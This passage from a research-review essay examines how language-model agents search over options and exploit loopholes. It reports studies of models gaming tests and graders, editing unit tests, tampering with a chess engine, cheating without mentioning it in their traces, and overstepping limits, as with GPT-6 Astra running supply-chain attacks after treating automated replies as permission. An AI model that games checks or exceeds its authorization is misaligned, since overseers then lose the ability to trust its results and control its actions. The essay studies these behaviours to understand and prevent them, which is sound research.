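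This is not evidence that language models satisfice instead of maximizing, because all the valid answers were equally good and a maximizer had no reason to continue after finding one. A test that could tell the two apart would need to use puzzles whose solutions differ in value, ask the model for the best one, and ensure that the predicted search reaches the best solution late. If a model still returned the first solution it reached, that would be evidence against maximization.

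A coding task can resemble either kind of puzzle. If the agent runs the test suite and all forty tests pass, no other solution can score higher, so stopping there is consistent with both maximizing and satisficing. Before it runs the tests, its options may differ in their chance of passing, as in the earlier example where the repair had a 90% chance and the rewrite 99%. An agent that takes the first promising idea would then try whichever option it thought of first, which might depend on how the task is worded.

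The study also shows that context can easily bring back an option that a model rarely chooses. On the six-solution puzzles, the models gave the last solution in name order only 4–10% of the time. When added facts left only one possible solution, the models found it 95–100% of the time on average, however rarely they had given it before. This gives some support to the argument that reading about an option can make up for never having practised it. But the added facts ruled out every alternative, whereas the description of a new tool only adds another option.

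### Why long searches break down

To take an argmax over a large set, an agent has to cover that set. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that reasoning models don't do this reliably. They call an exploration *systematic* if it takes only steps the problem allows, reaches a solution, and contains no unnecessary steps. Otherwise the model is *wandering*.

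They found that models wander in several ways. In a game where the player has to make 24 from four numbers, one model kept retrying the same sum, which makes 19, before it found an answer. Another alternated between two failed ideas until it reached its text limit. Models also skipped parts of the search space and continued from out-of-date positions. When six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, all of them missed a larger share as the number of orderings rose.

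Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to explain how this weakness can stay hidden. Suppose a solution lies $d$ decisions deep in a branching tree, the tree contains $m$ solutions, and $q$ is the chance that the model doesn't lose a branch at a given decision. The chance that it finds at least one solution is

$$p = 1-\big(1-q^{\,d-1}\big)^m.$$

With $q = 0.9$, the results are as follows.

| Decisions needed | One solution | Ten solutions |
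|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 2% | 15% |

A wandering model looks perfect when there are many solutions within a few decisions, but it fails when solutions are rare and take many decisions to reach. With the invoicing loophole, the agent can fake a pass in several ways, each taking only a few decisions. An unreliable search could easily find one of them and still miss nearly every plan as strange as those in the literature on edge instantiation.

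All six models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the point at which they failed is now mostly of historical interest. The experiment also made the models do all the work in text. A coding agent can write and run a program that tries every combination, which avoids forgetting branches. This works when a program, such as a test suite, can check each option, but it doesn't help the agent think of options it left out of the program.

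### Search without written words

A model might also compare options internally without writing about them. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) looked for this in Huginn, a small experimental model that reasons by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before answering, without writing the reasoning out. Huginn was trained with many different numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read off the answer it would give.

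Researchers gave Huginn 260 questions with four possible answers each and tracked the probability it assigned to each answer over 30 passes. At first the four answers were about equally likely. Then one pulled ahead, often a wrong answer that closely resembled the question. For example, when asked how to classify starfish, the model first favored "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". It switched in 32% of cases. In 72% of these switches, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option most similar to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The answer it switched to was correct 52% of the time.

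Cui and Ye call this a search. The model spent longer on questions with plausible wrong answers, and it never settled on an option when the correct answer was missing. But the questions supplied all four options, so the model didn't have to find any. Its probabilities could also have shifted because it gradually recognized more of the question, without comparing options step by step. The result shows that a network can assign probabilities to given options and revise them without writing. It doesn't show that larger models, which write out their reasoning, also work this way.

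Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes three explanations of why reasoning helps: the content of the written text, the sequence of internal states, and the extra computation that comes with producing more text. Wang argues that current evidence favours internal states as the default explanation, though not for every task. In some experiments, meaningless filler text gave much of the benefit of real reasoning, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes only from the content. Wang accepts that the written text matters more when a task forces the model to depend on it.

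In the deletion test, removing a long passage about a move the model hadn't chosen almost never changed its answer, but removing the passage about its chosen move often did. The researchers deleted text in both cases, so the content must matter in that game, even if the model also relies on its internal states. In the invoicing case, an agent could likewise compare the repair and the rewriting internally, then write only about the one it had picked, so a trace with a single option is weak evidence that the agent considered only one.

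### Does reward training narrow the options?

Reward training may also change which options a model considers. Models are usually trained on mathematics and code with *verifiable rewards*, which come from a program that checks the answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that this training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, and that the *base model*, the model before reward training, could already produce the same reasoning. In Hou and Tang's summary, trained models are more accurate on a single attempt, but base models solve more problems when given many attempts.

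This would fit the view that training strengthens what a model already does, though others dispute how generally that holds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can do more than this when it follows a curriculum, which presents tasks in a planned order. A curriculum could plausibly help because the model can build on its successes on easier tasks, so that solutions it would almost never have sampled become more common.

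The update rule explains why training tends to concentrate on one correct answer even when several earn the same reward. Suppose a model produces correct fix A 30% of the time, correct fix B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. A and B have the same advantage, but A is three times as common, so the average update reinforces it three times as strongly. If training continues this way in small steps until the model is right 99% of the time, A makes up about 95% of its answers and B about 4%. The chance that two sampled correct answers differ falls from 38% to about 8%.

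d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this chance before and after training. Their benchmark, ModeBench, uses five kinds of problem with several correct solutions, and its checking program records which solution a model gave. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with three methods on each kind of problem, and its correct answers became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for only 22.

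They also tested seven leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The models were almost always right, and their answers rarely varied. On one set of map-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly on all 1,024 attempts, but 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. Even with 512 attempts per problem, the models missed most known solutions. On the Python problems, where hundreds of solutions exist, they found between one and four. Nobody outside the companies can compare these models with versions that had no reward training, so outsiders can't tell from these figures why the answers varied so little.

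Reward training may not be the main cause of this narrowing in every model. Hou and Tang studied three successive training stages of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model. After the first stage, which trains a model to imitate example answers, it already gave its most common solution 64% of the time. The later stage with verifiable rewards produced no clear change. Narrowing can also be avoided. When d'Aliberti and colleagues kept one example of each solution the model had found and trained on all of them equally, both accuracy and variety improved.

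These studies count final answers, not the options a model considers while reasoning. A model could list five solutions in every trace and always pick the same one. Still, the results suggest that sampling a leading model many times is a poor way to learn what it could do, because a solution missing from 512 attempts may appear as soon as the context suggests it. A developer who watches an agent repair code honestly 500 times has good evidence about the 501st repair under the same conditions, but much less about what the agent will do when a new tool is available.

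The same concentration can help or harm, depending on which solution is most common early in training. If the model mostly makes honest repairs, training makes it even less likely to sample cheats that earn the same reward. But training can also displace honest repairs that would have passed, if cheating is already the model's most common way to pass.

### Traces that justify a decision

Even a trace that weighs several options may not compare them fairly. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied *motivated reasoning*, in which the reasoner already wants a particular conclusion and overemphasises the points that support it. This differs from vestigial reasoning, which has no effect on the answer. It also differs from a false report of how the model decided, because a trace can accurately record slanted reasoning.

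Researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to prefer one kind of answer. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then tested it on new questions, with written principles in the prompt that supported the opposite choice. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and less and increasingly misread them as supporting the choice it had learned. In one case, where the principle was to seek the greatest long-term benefit, the model recommended taking the smaller payoff now and played down the later one, saying "I may not even need it in a year".

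Another language model rated how slanted each trace was on a five-point scale, and its ratings were within one point of a human's for 46 of 50 traces. The slanted reasoning sometimes persuaded a small monitoring model, which recognized from the answer alone that the trained model had broken its principles but approved the same answer after reading the trace. The larger judge was much harder to mislead.

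This experiment resembles the test of changing the goal while keeping the options the same, and the trained model increasingly failed to switch to the new goal. In the invoicing case, the equivalent would be an agent that is told only correct invoices matter and then argues that correct invoices require passing the tests. Such an agent may still be choosing the best option by its own standard, but that standard comes from training, not the prompt.

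The set-up made this result more likely in two ways. First, in the main experiment, the prompts for the choices between payoffs asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, which could lead it to defend its first answer. When the researchers told it just to follow the principles, it complied more often, though in most settings its compliance still fell during training. Second, they rewarded the same kind of choice they later tested, so the model had a lot of practice at reaching the conclusion it defended. An agent with a new tool hasn't practised reaching a conclusion about that tool, although it may have practised reaching one about the importance of passing tests. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and trained it on its best and worst answers instead of using an ordinary policy gradient.

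Howe and Carroll's results are compatible with the deletion test, where the written analysis did affect the move. They believe their tasks didn't require written reasoning, and they cite research suggesting that traces become more reliable when a model can't solve the task without them. An agent's trace may therefore be a good guide to how it found a difficult rounding error but a poor guide to why it decided that editing the tests was acceptable.

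### Testing models whose traces are hidden

The most detailed evidence comes from models whose full traces outsiders can read, few of which are among the strongest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 played in the four-in-a-row tournament, but Chen and colleagues had to leave them out of the search-tree analysis because their makers release only summaries of their traces. ModeBench covers leading models from 2026, but only through their answers. A model that looks further ahead than the 13 in the board-game study might rely on what it finds at that depth, and this would be hard to detect from its answers alone.

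Outsiders can still run the tests that change the goal or add an option, since these require only the model's actions. A more serious limitation is that neither task gave a model a way to score well while defeating the task's purpose, because success meant simply winning at four-in-a-row or meeting a puzzle's conditions. To find out how models choose when such an option is among those they consider, researchers have to use tasks that contain a loophole.

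## What agents do with loopholes they did not meet in training

Picking the best of a few named options is harmless as long as every option is honest. Researchers can see what happens when one isn't by giving agents tasks that reward cheating, either on purpose or through a mistake in the task. An agent that cheats may have compared its options in context, followed a general habit of looking for whatever passes, or imitated the many human texts in which a programmer or an AI system cheats. If it is imitating, it should favour well-known tricks, and its cheating shouldn't depend much on reward training or on how much it gains.

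### Agents without language

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used only reward to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The researchers counted six phases of strategy, each of which gave the other team a new problem. Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders learned to keep the ramps out of reach. After several hundred million rounds, the seekers were exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. An agent standing on a box could move the box with it, so seekers rode boxes up to the shelters and looked inside.

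The agents found the flaw by acting, without being told about it. Exploiting it earned reward, and this made the behaviour common, as the policy-gradient update predicts for an exploit that is rare but still gets sampled. The competition probably helped, because each new defence reduced the reward from old strategies. Zhong and colleagues recall a similar case from 1998, in which an evolutionary program for landing simulated aircraft got a perfect score through a numerical error that turned an enormous force into zero. A process that tries many things and keeps what scores well can find very strange solutions without understanding them.

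An agent of this kind can also miss an easy opportunity. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that compared routes by whether they led to the coin would have stopped to get it.

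In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent may have run into most of its coins by accident. The coin wasn't completely irrelevant, though, because Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the visible coin less often than their measurements with an invisible coin predict.

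A surprisingly small change in training fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. The change separated the coin from the end of the level, which had always gone together in the original training, like the goal and the red object in Turner's example.

Neither experiment shows an agent without language exploiting a loophole the first time it appears. The flaw in the hide-and-seek physics was there throughout training. The CoinRun agent met something new at test time but mostly behaved as it had in training. Both results fit the critics' account of policy-gradient training well.

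### Cheating without a prompt

Language models can adapt without further training. Pan, Jones and colleagues called one form of this *in-context reward hacking* in a 2024 paper on feedback loops. In their standard example, a model writes social media posts to attract engagement, reads its earlier posts, and makes the next ones more controversial. Engagement and toxicity both rise, although the model's parameters never change.

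This is a modest form of search. The model doesn't have to foresee that controversial posts get more of a reaction, because it can revise its last post and see how people respond. But it shows that text in the context can have some of the effects that updates have in training.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the invoicing one. They told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. The models were unlikely to win honestly, but they could tamper with the game. Reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, often tried this unprompted. Earlier chat models such as GPT-4o mostly needed prompting, such as being told that normal play wouldn't work.

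The reasoning models may have worked out for themselves what the researchers had to tell the others, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the two groups also differed in training and general ability. Tampering with a computer opponent is also a familiar idea from stories, so the models may have been imitating those. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the chess game as a toy setting.

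METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, saw cheating on tasks it had tried to make cheat-proof. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, gamed the score in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

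In more than 99% of its HCAST runs, o3 either found no loophole or did not use one, unless it cheated without METR noticing. METR thinks it may have missed a lot of cheating. It suggests that the model cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. This fits the premise that context can supply an option, but RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran with different supporting software.

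In a task about programming-contest problems, the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored where it could read them, and wrote code to fetch them. This favours habit over reasoning in context as the explanation, because nothing in the context gave the agent reason to believe the answers were there. METR counted the attempts as cheating because they looked like behaviour that training might have instilled, but it couldn't inspect the training to check.

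METR also asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no all ten times. Misunderstanding therefore isn't a good explanation for that plan, though on some other tasks o3 reliably answered yes.

METR wrote instructions for a classifier that looks for cheating in reasoning traces, and OpenAI ran it on a subset of 2,752 earlier requests to o3. METR confirmed that the flagged traces contained reasoning about cheating, much like the explanations in o3's visible output. This makes it less likely that o3 cheated purely by reflex, but a model can write out a plan without comparing it with any other.

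Simple imitation of people also explains this behavior poorly. METR pays its human testers for high scores, so they have a reason to cheat, but it knows of only one who did anything similar. A model could still be imitating people's writing about cheating, which is far more common than cheating among METR's testers.

### What a prohibition changes

If a model compares its options against the goal in the prompt, a clear prohibition should change its choice. METR tested this on one task by adding four instructions and running o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to game the reward made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR cautions that the model could probably tell this scenario was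 contrived.

Zhong and colleagues had much more success. They used a language model to alter the tests in existing coding problems, either by changing one expected value or by adding a test that contradicted another. For the larger tasks, they discarded any altered version whose tests passed with the original repair or with no repair. The table gives cheating rates for contradictory tests before and after a change.

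| Change | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one, short problems | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one, real projects | 66% → 54% | – |
| Option to stop and call for a human, real projects | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification, pass all the tests, and leave the tests unmodified. Nobody can honestly do all three when two tests contradict each other, so a model that wrote a special case was obeying one instruction while violating another. Some of the 92% is better described as handling conflicting instructions badly than as defiance. The strictest prompt removed the conflict by telling the model to stop if a test contradicted the description, explain the problem, and not shape the code to fit the test.

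GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% is hard to explain by a rigid habit of making tests pass. The tests and the available tricks stayed the same, but changing the instructions reversed the model's choice, as one would expect if it compared options. However, following an explicit order to stop is also a trained habit, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 compared options. The strict prompt helped far less on real projects.

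The contrast with METR's result may arise because an instruction to stop and report gives the model an acceptable way to fail at a hard task, which an instruction not to cheat doesn't. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a run by calling for a human, cheating by both OpenAI models fell by more than three quarters. A model that maximized only test passes would ignore that option, because stopping doesn't pass the tests.

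The same offer had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar split when they told models what to do if a task proved impossible. Gaming fell sharply in models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed the same or rose slightly in the others. The instruction also worked better on a data-entry exercise than on code. In the data-entry exercise, it brought the gaming rate down to 7% for xAI's Grok and below 3% for every other model.

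Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried forbidding the specific exploit in each task. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed to begin with. Gaming almost disappeared in an exercise about recording sales. The researchers point out that a real user can't write such a precise prohibition without knowing the exploit in advance. For example, the invoicing developer would have to think of edits to expected values before forbidding them.

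The tricks differed by company. Zhong and colleagues sorted successful cheats into four kinds, and found that each kind made up more than 14% of the cheats by GPT-5 and by o3 on contradictory real-project tests. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their cheats, so making the tests read-only was especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1. Relying on one trick looks like a narrow habit or an imitated one, while the variety in the OpenAI models fits either a broad habit or a real comparison of options. That variety is also closer to Arbital's warning about the nearest unblocked strategy.

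Models didn't cheat only as a last resort. They cheated more on impossible versions of easy problems than of hard ones, perhaps because an agent needs to understand a project before it can fake passing its tests. Letting models submit several times, with feedback on failures, raised the average cheating rate on real-project tasks with contradictory tests only from 33% to 38%.

### Reasoning switched off and turned up

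The most direct test of whether written reasoning brings maximization back is to turn off a model's reasoning and see whether it exploits fewer loopholes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran a test close to this. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want, five of them unrelated to coding. In the data-entry setting, one of the files that should describe a task is empty, and the checking program checks only the answer's format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another setting, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant.

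The two Claude models the researchers tested, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, gamed at their highest or tied-for-highest rate with reasoning switched off. This is evidence against the simple version of the argument, in which a model needs to reason to exploit a loophole. The researchers suggest that reasoning could help by giving a model that initially tends to cheat a chance to change course.

All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was clearest for OpenAI's models. But every model had at least one setting where extra effort reduced gaming. In the sales exercise, more effort made the Claude models more honest and made o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro less honest.

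These results are consistent, because reasoning can affect both how often a model notices a loophole and how often it takes one it has noticed. In a made-up example, a model without reasoning notices the loophole in 50% of runs and takes it in 60% of those, for a total of 30%. With a little reasoning, it notices the loophole in 60% of runs and takes it in 35% of those, for a total of 21%. With a lot of reasoning, it notices the loophole in 90% of runs and still takes it in 35% of those, for a total of about 32%. These totals roughly match the pattern in the Claude models, even though reasoning makes the example model less likely to take a loophole it notices.

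The choice of settings probably also makes reasoning look less important than it could be. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately chose exploits that even weak models could carry out, and some prompts nearly give the exploit away. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt states which wrong answer will score well. Reasoning can't help a model much in noticing a loophole that the prompt has already described. It should matter more when a tool's description looks harmless and its misuse takes several steps to work out.

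They also compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being one model before and after reward training for reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%, so the earlier models already gamed at between 37% and 76% of the later rate. A good part of the behaviour therefore came from something other than this reward training. Imitation of human text is an obvious candidate, but companies had also trained these earlier models in other ways. The pair with the smallest rise started from an Olmo model that had learned to imitate the traces of other reasoning models.

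The increase averaged 301% on coding and 43% in the other settings. All of these models had received rewards for mathematics and code, so this pattern is what one would expect from a trained habit that partly carries over to new tasks. Growing ability explains some of the increase, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the data-entry exercise to cheat. After training, models also wrote more often about what makes gaming possible, for example that an invented answer would pass. The researchers can't say how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it teaches.

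None of these studies ran the best test of the four premises, which would give the same model the same new tool with reasoning on and off, and with the misuse either spelled out or left for the model to discover. If the comparison account is right, reasoning should make the most difference when the model has to discover the misuse. A trained habit or an imitated trick should depend less on reasoning and more on whether the situation looks familiar. To be sure the tool was new, researchers would need a model with public training data, such as Olmo. They could also vary how much the misuse raises the score, since an agent that compares scores should respond to the size of the gain.

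### When cheating spoils the measurement

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to disrupt measurements of what models can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

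| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR didn't trust any of these figures as a measure of ability. The first follows its standard practice of counting cheating as failure, so an agent gets no credit for a task it cheated on but could have done honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks, so cheating was evidently common there. A model that compares options might cheat on long tasks because honest work is less likely to succeed, but a habit of taking the easiest way to pass would produce the same pattern. METR also thinks the rate of cheating can depend on the wording of its prompts as well as on the model.

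The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must break into a simulated system and find hidden text while staying within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to go outside those limits as cheating, and reports that every model tested made such attempts some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, but its monitor found no cheating in about nine runs out of ten.

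More capable models did not cheat more across AISI's tests, and AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. Zhong and colleagues, however, had found that stronger models generally cheated more on coding tasks, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. If a more powerful search were enough to produce cheating, cheating should increase more consistently with capability.

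Models in AISI's tests often cheated without writing anything about it in their traces, which suggests habit. Earlier experiments, summarized by METR (2025), found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its trace almost always revealed that it had used the clue. If the same holds in AISI's tests, many of the silent cheats were moves the models could make without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 is a doubtful case because it decides when to reason and rarely wrote a trace for the action in question.

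When models did discuss cheating, some considered whether an action would break the rules and decided against it, while others went ahead after considering the same question. The models that decided against it matter just as much for the argument about maximizers, because they rejected a loophole they had considered and that would have served their goal. If they were choosing the option they rated highest, the rules must have affected their ratings.

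In one run, the model went much further. AISI had mistakenly made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach AISI's own testing systems through an outside internet service. It did no damage. This looks more like a search for further options than a stock trick, but a persistent habit of trying one thing after another could produce the same behavior.

### Out of bounds in simulation

In another exercise, models went outside the intended scope on the open internet. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, and Scientific American reports that AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs (8%). Runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Some of the 19 involved contact with real people.

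The instructions were looser than AISI had intended. They named the networks in scope but, as OpenAI notes, didn't explain how the agents could use their internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that the tasks were nearly impossible, which may have pushed persistent agents to be more creative. The chess study and the tests by Zhong and colleagues also had loose instructions and nearly impossible tasks. Cheating rates on tasks without a workable honest solution are a poor guide to how often a model cheats when it has one.

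AISI followed up on September 28, 2026, with a fully simulated test of unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Some of the other runs may have included partial attempts. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this kind of activity.

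The set-up pushed Astra toward the attack. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. Like the nudge in the chess study, such a summary makes the permitted options look less valuable. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so an unclear boundary can't explain every case.

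Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated instruction to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. According to Punto Informatico, Astra also argued that the attack was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it. A model that rated options only by whether they reached the target would have little reason to make such arguments. Astra's reasoning at least treated permission as relevant, but it accepted very weak evidence of it. This resembles the motivated reasoning that Howe and Carroll trained into a small model.

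A completed attack took many coordinated steps, far more than the faked pass in the invoicing case requires, so a simple reflex is unlikely to explain it. But supply-chain attacks are a well-documented crime, so Astra may have recognized an opportunity to follow a known plan instead of inventing one. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

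OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI figure, in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A few days after release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

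Both sets of results could be accurate. Astra may have learned restraint in situations like those OpenAI tested but had less relevant practice with those AISI constructed. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, so it may also reflect Astra being better than Sol at completing a long attack once it starts one.

Models are still becoming more capable. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) described a simulated company network that AISI built with no deliberate route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI says the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned across systems. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended,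 and the network had no human defenders.

This was the assigned task, so the result doesn't measure how often models cheat. It does weaken the hope that models' candidate sets will contain only options that somebody has already described to them. But a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. An agent repairing three failing tests would seldom have that long to look for an unusual way to pass, and it wouldn't need that long if the test folder were unlocked.

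## What the reasoning aims at: reward, the grader's approval or the task

The harm a good search can do depends on the scorer, the standard the agent uses to rate the options it finds. When a coding agent rewrites the expected values in the invoicing tests, we can't tell from the edit alone which standard it used. It may have been aiming for reward, for the grader's approval, or for passing tests because the developer asked for them. It may also have wrongly concluded that the developer wanted the tests changed.

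### Four possible targets

The *reward signal* is the number used in training. The *grader's approval* is a favourable verdict, whether or not it results in a number. The *task as stated* is what the request literally asks for, which here is forty passing tests. *What the user meant* is an invoicing program that calculates totals correctly.

The original story barely distinguishes these targets. Rewriting the tests is the surer way to make them pass, so an agent with any of the first three targets would do it. Two changes to the story would distinguish the targets. In the first, the agent learns that the grader will ignore the project's test folder and run a clean copy of the tests. In the second, which could happen only during training, the agent can write any number into the file that holds its reward, but doing so ends the session with the tests failing and a negative verdict from the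 grader.

| What the agent learns | Wants reward | Wants approval | Wants the task as stated | Wants what the user meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test folder is unlocked | Rewrites the tests | Rewrites the tests | Rewrites the tests | Repairs the code |
| The grader will run a clean copy | Repairs the code | Repairs the code | Rewrites the tests | Repairs the code |
| It can set its own reward and fail the tests | Sets the reward | Rewrites the tests | Rewrites the tests | Repairs the code |

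An agent that seeks approval behaves well in the second row, so it is hard to tell from one that aims to handle the invoices well. Researchers can tell them apart only if the grader rewards something the user doesn't want and the agent knows this. Only the third row distinguishes an agent that seeks reward from one that seeks approval. After training, an agent could pursue the reward signal only by acting as though training were still going on.

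### Turner's answer to the evidence of cheating

By 2025, language models were cheating on tests often enough that people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 essay. In December he answered that it didn't. He had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong before he remembered that the essay was about something else.

Turner blamed the phrase "reward hacking", which Dario Amodei and colleagues defined in 2016 broadly enough to cover two behaviours. One is reward optimization, in which an AI tries to raise its numerical reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. The other is specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. Turner predicted that policy-gradient training won't produce systems that mainly optimize reward, and he argued that nearly all the reward hacking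 researchers have observed is specification gaming.

A mention of reward in a trace doesn't establish what the model is aiming for. Suppose the invoicing agent writes, "to get higher reward, I should change the expected values." Turner gives four possible readings. The model may be using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well. It may be repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may want reward as a means to something else. Or it may value reward for itself, the only reading his essay argued against.

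Turner does think reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Besides his concession about pretraining, he worries that models have learned a stereotype in which clever AIs always chase reward, and may come to act it out because they take themselves to be clever AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model put reward first on purpose, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't do this unprompted, and he wrote down what would prove him wrong. A credible published result would have to show a trained system that meets three conditions:

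- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task done and the task done without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

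A second, harder prediction adds evidence that the system isn't merely imitating what people have written about misbehaving AI.

For support, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude gradually to modify its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Even a count several times higher would be far below 70%, but the experiment tests only tampering. An agent could also choose its actions for the sake of reward without tampering, and Turner accepts that nobody knows how to test for that reliably.

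### Wanting to solve the task

A commenter on Turner's essay accepted the distinction but thought that models like o3 had moved some way toward what Turner denied. On this view, o3 "wants" to solve the task and will sometimes do strange new things that training never explicitly rewarded, as long as they fit its sense of what counts as solving. That sense is closer to reward than to human intention, because it can include tampering with the test code. This fits o3's statement to METR that one of its cheating plans went against the user's intention.

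The commenter doubted that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, and thought the drive was probably limited to certain kinds of coding. But if later models went further in the same direction, reinforcement learning would become unsafe for reasons similar to those that made people fear pure reward optimizers.

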